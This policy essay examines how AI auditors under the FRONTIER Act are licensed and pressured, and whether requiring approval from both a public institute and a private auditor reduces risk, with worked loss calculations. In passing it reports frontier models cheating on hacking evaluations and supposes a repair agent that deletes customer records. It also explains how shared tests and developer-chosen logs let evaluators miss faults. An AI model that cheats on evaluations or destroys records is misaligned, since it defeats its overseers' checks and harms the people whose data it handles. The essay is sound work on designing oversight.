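Licensing would improve the incentives of an auditor that depends on its clients. Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary could revoke the licence of an IVO that hid a fault, and no very large developer could then use it for these assessments. An IVO with three equal clients would be better off reporting a fault if it thought the chance of being caught hiding it was more than about one in three.

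The act also gives IVOs a reason to report problems. If a model's safeguards prove inadequate, an IVO that had verified them keeps its licence only if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to apply. An IVO could therefore protect itself by listing every conceivable fault, and the under secretary might miss the serious one in a long report.

Other parts of the act weaken these incentives. IVOs would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed, unless a victim could prove wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. The immunity has a reasonable purpose, because few firms would risk a trillion-dollar claim for an audit fee. But investors' ability to sue helps keep financial auditors careful, and without a similar threat, the main sanction for IVOs would be losing their licence.

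Government may hesitate to use that sanction. Andersen's collapse had left only four large accounting firms when KPMG admitted in 2005 to selling illegal tax shelters. Prosecutors accepted $456 million and postponed the charges, and many observers believed they did so because they feared losing another large firm. If only two or three IVOs existed, the under secretary would face the same problem.

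Fathom proposes a competitive market of verifiers. Competition might produce better methods, but it could also let a developer find a more lenient auditor. Under the act, a developer could replace an IVO after a critical report without explaining why. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on the number of IVOs, their independence and whether they had enough capacity. These reports could reveal that developers were shopping for lenient auditors, but would not prevent it.

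The Gujarat reforms suggest changing who assigns and pays the auditor. The bill already requires large developers to pay a registration fee, so Congress could raise that fee to cover auditors' pay and have the under secretary assign each developer an IVO for a fixed term.

### A licensor with political masters

An under secretary who assigned, paid and licensed the auditors would have more ways to punish a strict one. The commerce secretary's department promotes American business, and in 2026 the secretary restricted Anthropic's models at the president's direction, according to a US official. If an IVO reported that a model the Pentagon wanted was unsafe to run unsupervised, the under secretary could decide that technology had made the IVO's methods obsolete, which is a ground for revoking its license under the act. The under secretary could also easily challenge the IVO's independence from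 the AI industry, since so many evaluators have worked for developers or married people who did. The under secretary could also license inexperienced firms with friends in government.

Expert panels would advise on licences but could not overrule the under secretary. General federal law usually gives licence holders notice and a chance to correct a fault before they lose a licence. An IVO that lost its licence could sue, but its clients would have to find another auditor while the case went on. The act guarantees a quick hearing to a developer subject to an emergency order, but not to an IVO that loses its licence.

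The accounting board has faced this kind of pressure. Congress gave its members some protection from dismissal, but the Supreme Court struck that down in 2010, and the SEC can now remove them at will. Jay Clayton, who now leads Trump's Super Intelligence Force, replaced all five members in 2017 when he chaired the SEC. The SEC dismissed the next chairman in 2021, under President Biden, and the chair after that left in 2025, reportedly at the request of the SEC's new head. In the same year the House voted to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC, but the provision violated the Senate's budget rules. It is hard to tell how much this turnover weakened inspections. An audit firm was at less risk than an IVO would be, because inspectors had detailed standards to apply and the firm had hundreds of other clients that could defend it.

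The act does contain one useful protection against federal politics. State attorneys general could opt in to receive IVOs' reports, and could sue a developer that broke its duties. That would make it hard for a federal official to hide a critical report, though the official could still ignore it. The attorneys general could not stop an IVO from losing its licence or make a developer follow the IVO's advice.

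Two further changes would protect strict auditors from both developers and officials. Congress could require the under secretary to publish the reasons for each revocation and keep the licence in force until an independent judge had reviewed those reasons. It could also assign IVOs to developers by lottery, as in Gujarat, so that neither companies nor the government could steer work to a favourite. The draw would need at least three or four qualified IVOs without ties to the developers, and nobody knows how many organisations would apply.

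## Is it safer to require approval from both?

Under the FRONTIER Act, a private auditor would judge a developer's safeguards, and a government official could act on the judgement or ignore it. A stricter rule would require approval from both a public institute and a private auditor before an agent got more autonomy. Fewer unsafe agents would get through, as long as the two bodies didn't make the same mistakes or relax because the other was checking. The rule would also block more agents that are safe. In the worked example below, requiring both approvals cuts the expected loss by about 40% if the two bodies err independently, and by nothing if their errors fully overlap.

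### Two judges and two kinds of error

Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared two kinds of organisation whose members sometimes misjudge projects. In a hierarchy, every judge must approve a project, while in a polyarchy one approval is enough. The hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects but rejects more good ones. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026) notes that Felipe Csaszar tested these predictions on mutual funds and found that funds whose managers had to agree bought fewer bad stocks but missed more good ones.

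The same arithmetic applies to two approvers of AI agents. The numbers here are invented, because nobody has measured how often an institute or an auditor misjudges an agent. Suppose 10% of agents are unsafe, approving an unsafe agent causes a loss of 100, and refusing a safe one causes a loss of 2. The institute approves 20% of unsafe agents and refuses 30% of safe ones. The auditor is more lenient, approving 40% of unsafe agents and refusing 10% of safe ones.

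If *a* is the share of unsafe agents approved and *r* the share of safe agents refused, the expected loss per agent is 0.1 × 100 × *a* + 0.9 × 2 × *r*, or 10*a* + 1.8*r*. For the public body alone, that is 2 + 0.54 = 2.54. If both must approve and their errors are independent, together they approve 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of unsafe agents and refuse 1 − (0.7 × 0.9) = 37% of safe ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 agents.

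| Rule | Unsafe agents approved, of 100 | Safe agents refused, of 900 | Expected loss per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public body alone | 20 | 270 | 2.54 |
| Private body alone | 40 | 90 | 4.18 |
| Both must approve, independent errors | 8 | 333 | 1.47 |
| Both must approve, errors overlap fully | 20 | 270 | 2.54 |
| Either is enough, independent errors | 52 | 27 | 5.25 |
| Refuse every agent | 0 | 900 | 1.80 |

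In the fourth row, the private body accepts every agent, safe or unsafe, that the public body accepts, so requiring its approval as well changes no decision. If instead the two never misjudged the same agent, because each spotted what the other missed, the loss would fall to 0.72.

The last row shows that, with these inputs, a ban on extra autonomy leads to a smaller loss than relying on either body alone. Only requiring approval from two bodies with largely separate errors does better than the ban.

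### When refusals cost more

The ranking depends on *c*, the loss from a needless refusal. The total loss is 0.8 + 0.333*c* when both must approve independently, 4 + 0.09*c* for the private body alone, 5.2 + 0.027*c* when either is enough, and 0.9*c* for refusing everything. Refusing everything has the lowest loss while *c* is below about 1.4. Requiring both is best from there to about 13, the private body alone from 13 to 19, and accepting either body's approval above 19. The public body alone is never best. If the two bodies' errors overlap fully, refusing everything is best until *c* reaches about 3.2, which is above the 2 assumed in the table.

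A low *c* fits an agent whose work engineers can keep checking, even if doing so is somewhat tedious. A high *c* might fit an agent that defends hospitals against hackers, since an attack could succeed while the agent waits for a human signature. So it might be reasonable to require approval from both bodies for the first agent but not for the second. Li and Hai (2026) prove a general version of this in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, showing that as false approvals become more harmful, the best rule never requires fewer approvals.

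### Why separate reviewers make the same mistakes

Two bodies can make the same mistake without communicating. In the 1980s some engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and using the majority output. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two American universities, told not to discuss the work with one another, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile.

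The versions were very good individually, and 23 of them were right on more than 99.9% of a million tests. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as expected if they had failed independently. Roughly half the faults involved more than one version. Four programmers made the same wrong assumption about comparing angles, and one of the most experienced programmers shared several faults with others. Supporters of the method replied that teams following better practices would share fewer faults, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that their result held for every program.

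The explanation that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone probably applies to agents too. If the repair agent deletes records only after working for three days, an institute and an auditor that each test it for two days will both miss the fault, however little they have in common.

Approvers may also use AI to read an agent's logs, as METR's investigators did after the attack on Hugging Face. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. The more accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had built them. Models used as judges overrated less accurate models because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves.

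Adding more AI reviewers may therefore help very little. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the majority did not always choose that answer.

Li and Hai measured the overlap on tasks closer to approval, such as deciding whether a program is correct, using 174,384 verdicts from 28 models. Among openly downloadable models from different families, the correlation averaged about 0.6, where 0 means unrelated judgements and 1 means identical ones. If the two approvers in the example had those correlations, the loss from requiring both would rise from 1.47 to about 2.10 under Li and Hai's assumptions. Requiring both would then keep only two fifths of its saving over using the public body alone, and would be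 worse than refusing everything. Institutions aren't language models, so 2.10 illustrates how quickly the benefit can shrink rather than estimating the actual loss.

### Tests, access and information in common

UK AISI, a public evaluator, and METR, a private one, come about as close as any pair in the field to measuring the same trend. Both estimate time horizons, meaning the length of the tasks a model can finish by itself, measured by how long human experts need to do them. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), UK AISI estimated in February that the horizon for hacking tasks was doubling every 4.7 months, and called its estimates consistent with METR's 4.2 months for programming.

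Their agreement is some evidence that the trend is real, but because they share a method, they can also miss the same things. By May, the best models were succeeding on nearly all of UK AISI's longest tasks, so the tasks could no longer measure the limits of those models' abilities. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities were getting harder to measure. A model can also mislead both evaluators by cheating. UK AISI found that all five models it examined cheated in some hacking tests, in 8% to 14% of runs, and cheating also badly compromised METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

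Evaluators also share software. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) reports that the firm Frontier Security used UK AISI's benchmark software to evaluate Kimi, a Chinese model. Reusing a good public test makes sense, but a fault in it could mislead both a public and a private approver.

Separate tests take a lot of work to build, so evaluators will keep sharing them. In December UK AISI revealed that it had spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a simulated company network for testing hacking skills. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours, the first time the institute used it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. If two approvers each had their own test, both would have to keep replacing them.

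Different tests would still not be enough if the developer supplied all the evidence. Suppose the company gave both approvers the same selection of the repair agent's logs, which left out the night when the agent deleted customer records. Both would approve, however carefully they read the logs. Similarly, Boeing's safety analysis described a weaker version of MCAS to the FAA's engineers, and a second regulator reading the same document would have made the same mistake. Access terms can cause the same problem, since two evaluators who may interview only employees on the company's list will hear the same accounts. Shared staff and training add to the overlap.

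The easiest remedy is probably to let each approver choose its own evidence. One approver could run the agent in a copy of the service while the other drew random samples from the live logs. Each should also record its verdict before it sees the other's. They could then compare findings and investigate any disagreements.

### Leaving it to the other one

The example assumes that neither body changes its behaviour when the other also reviews agents. An understaffed public institute might skip the long runs, trusting the auditor to do them, while the auditor assumes that the institute would have spotted anything serious. If the institute then approved 35% of unsafe agents and the auditor 60%, both would approve 21%, compared with the 20% that the institute approved when it worked alone.

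*Dynamic screening* (2022) formally describes a related effect. When a fixed number of candidates must pass, adding a screening stage requires looser standards at every stage, and the final group can be worse than one chosen by a single test. A government that promised developers a certain rate of approvals could create this problem by adding a second approver.

### The agent that repairs live software

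Requiring both approvals looks sensible when the company wants its agent to install repairs for four days with no engineer. A refusal does little harm, since engineers go on reading the repairs, but after a mistaken approval the agent could destroy records that nobody can restore. The two bodies would probably bring different skills. The institute might know how foreign hackers could take over the agent, and the auditor might know how a customer database fails.

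Dividing the tests between the two bodies covers more faults, but no test is checked by a second body. If only the auditor tests for deleted records and it misses the fault, the institute's approval gives no protection against it. Both bodies need to run their own tests for the few faults that would do irreversible damage.

Extending the agent's freedom in steps, from an hour to a day to four days, gives the approvers more chances to refuse a safe agent. If both had to approve each step and every verdict were independent, with the error rates above, a safe agent would be approved at all three steps only 25% of the time. The approvers could reduce these refusals by requiring only the auditor's approval for the first step, since an hour's repairs are easy to check and mostly easy to undo.

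Approval also has to be easier to withdraw than to give. Once the agent is running, either body alone should be able to suspend it. Otherwise, an institute that saw records disappearing would have to persuade the auditor before anyone could suspend the agent.

### When the government is the customer

The assumption that the public body is strict is least plausible when the government wants the agent for itself. Suppose a department wants the agent to repair the software that pays pensions. The minister hopes to save money, and the institute answers to the same government. If the institute then approves 60% of unsafe agents and refuses 10% of safe ones, relying on it alone gives a loss of 6.18, compared with 4.18 for the private body alone. Requiring approval from both reduces the loss to 2.74.

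That reduction in loss disappears if the auditor also wants to please the government. An auditor that sells the department other services might not object to an agent that the institute had passed, and if the two made all the same errors, the loss would return to 4.18. For government purchases, someone other than the purchasing department should choose and pay the auditor. In the United States, that could be the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress.

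Military use is harder still because the government decides which auditors get security clearances and could grant them only to agreeable firms. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that a private firm's refusal matters most in this area, and also that the government may punish the firm for it.

### Disagreement, delay and shopping around

If their errors were independent, the two bodies in the example would disagree about 350 of every 1,000 agents. About 13% of those would be unsafe, slightly more than the 10% among all agents, so a split verdict is no reassurance. Among the agents both approve, only 1.4% would be unsafe. At these costs, approval is worthwhile only when the chance of an unsafe agent is below about 2%, so a split verdict should count as a refusal.

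If one refuses, the institute and the audit firm could exchange evidence and run a joint test on the disputed point, or approve something narrower, such as one day's work without access to the database. If they disagree about how much risk is tolerable, more testing will not help, and a minister or legislature should set the standard publicly. Giving a politician the casting vote on individual agents would be a mistake, because lobbying would shift to that one office and agents could be approved without both signatures.

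Requiring both approvals stops a developer from going only to the easier approver, as it would if either were enough, but the developer can still shop among auditors. If it could try three private bodies like the one in the example, with unrelated errors, about 16 unsafe agents in 100 would get both signatures instead of eight, and the loss would rise to 2.11. Resubmitting also raises the chance of approval. An unsafe agent with an 8% chance of passing both reviews has a 34% chance of passing at least once in five attempts, if each attempt is judged afresh. Approvers could require the developer to report every earlier refusal and explain what has changed since.

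*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) weighs the benefit of more evaluation against its cost. In the example, a second independent approver saves 1.07 per agent, so it is worth having only if its fees and the extra waiting cost less than that. If its errors overlap as much as those of Li and Hai's models, the saving drops to 0.44.

Reviewing in sequence saves work. If the auditor goes first, it rejects 150 of the 1,000 agents, and the institute's scarce staff review only the other 850. But a 14-day audit followed by a 30-day government review takes 44 days, compared with 30 if they run at the same time, and an institute that knows the auditor has already approved an agent may review it less carefully. If the developer could replace an agent's model within weeks, running the reviews at the same time is probably worth the duplicated work.
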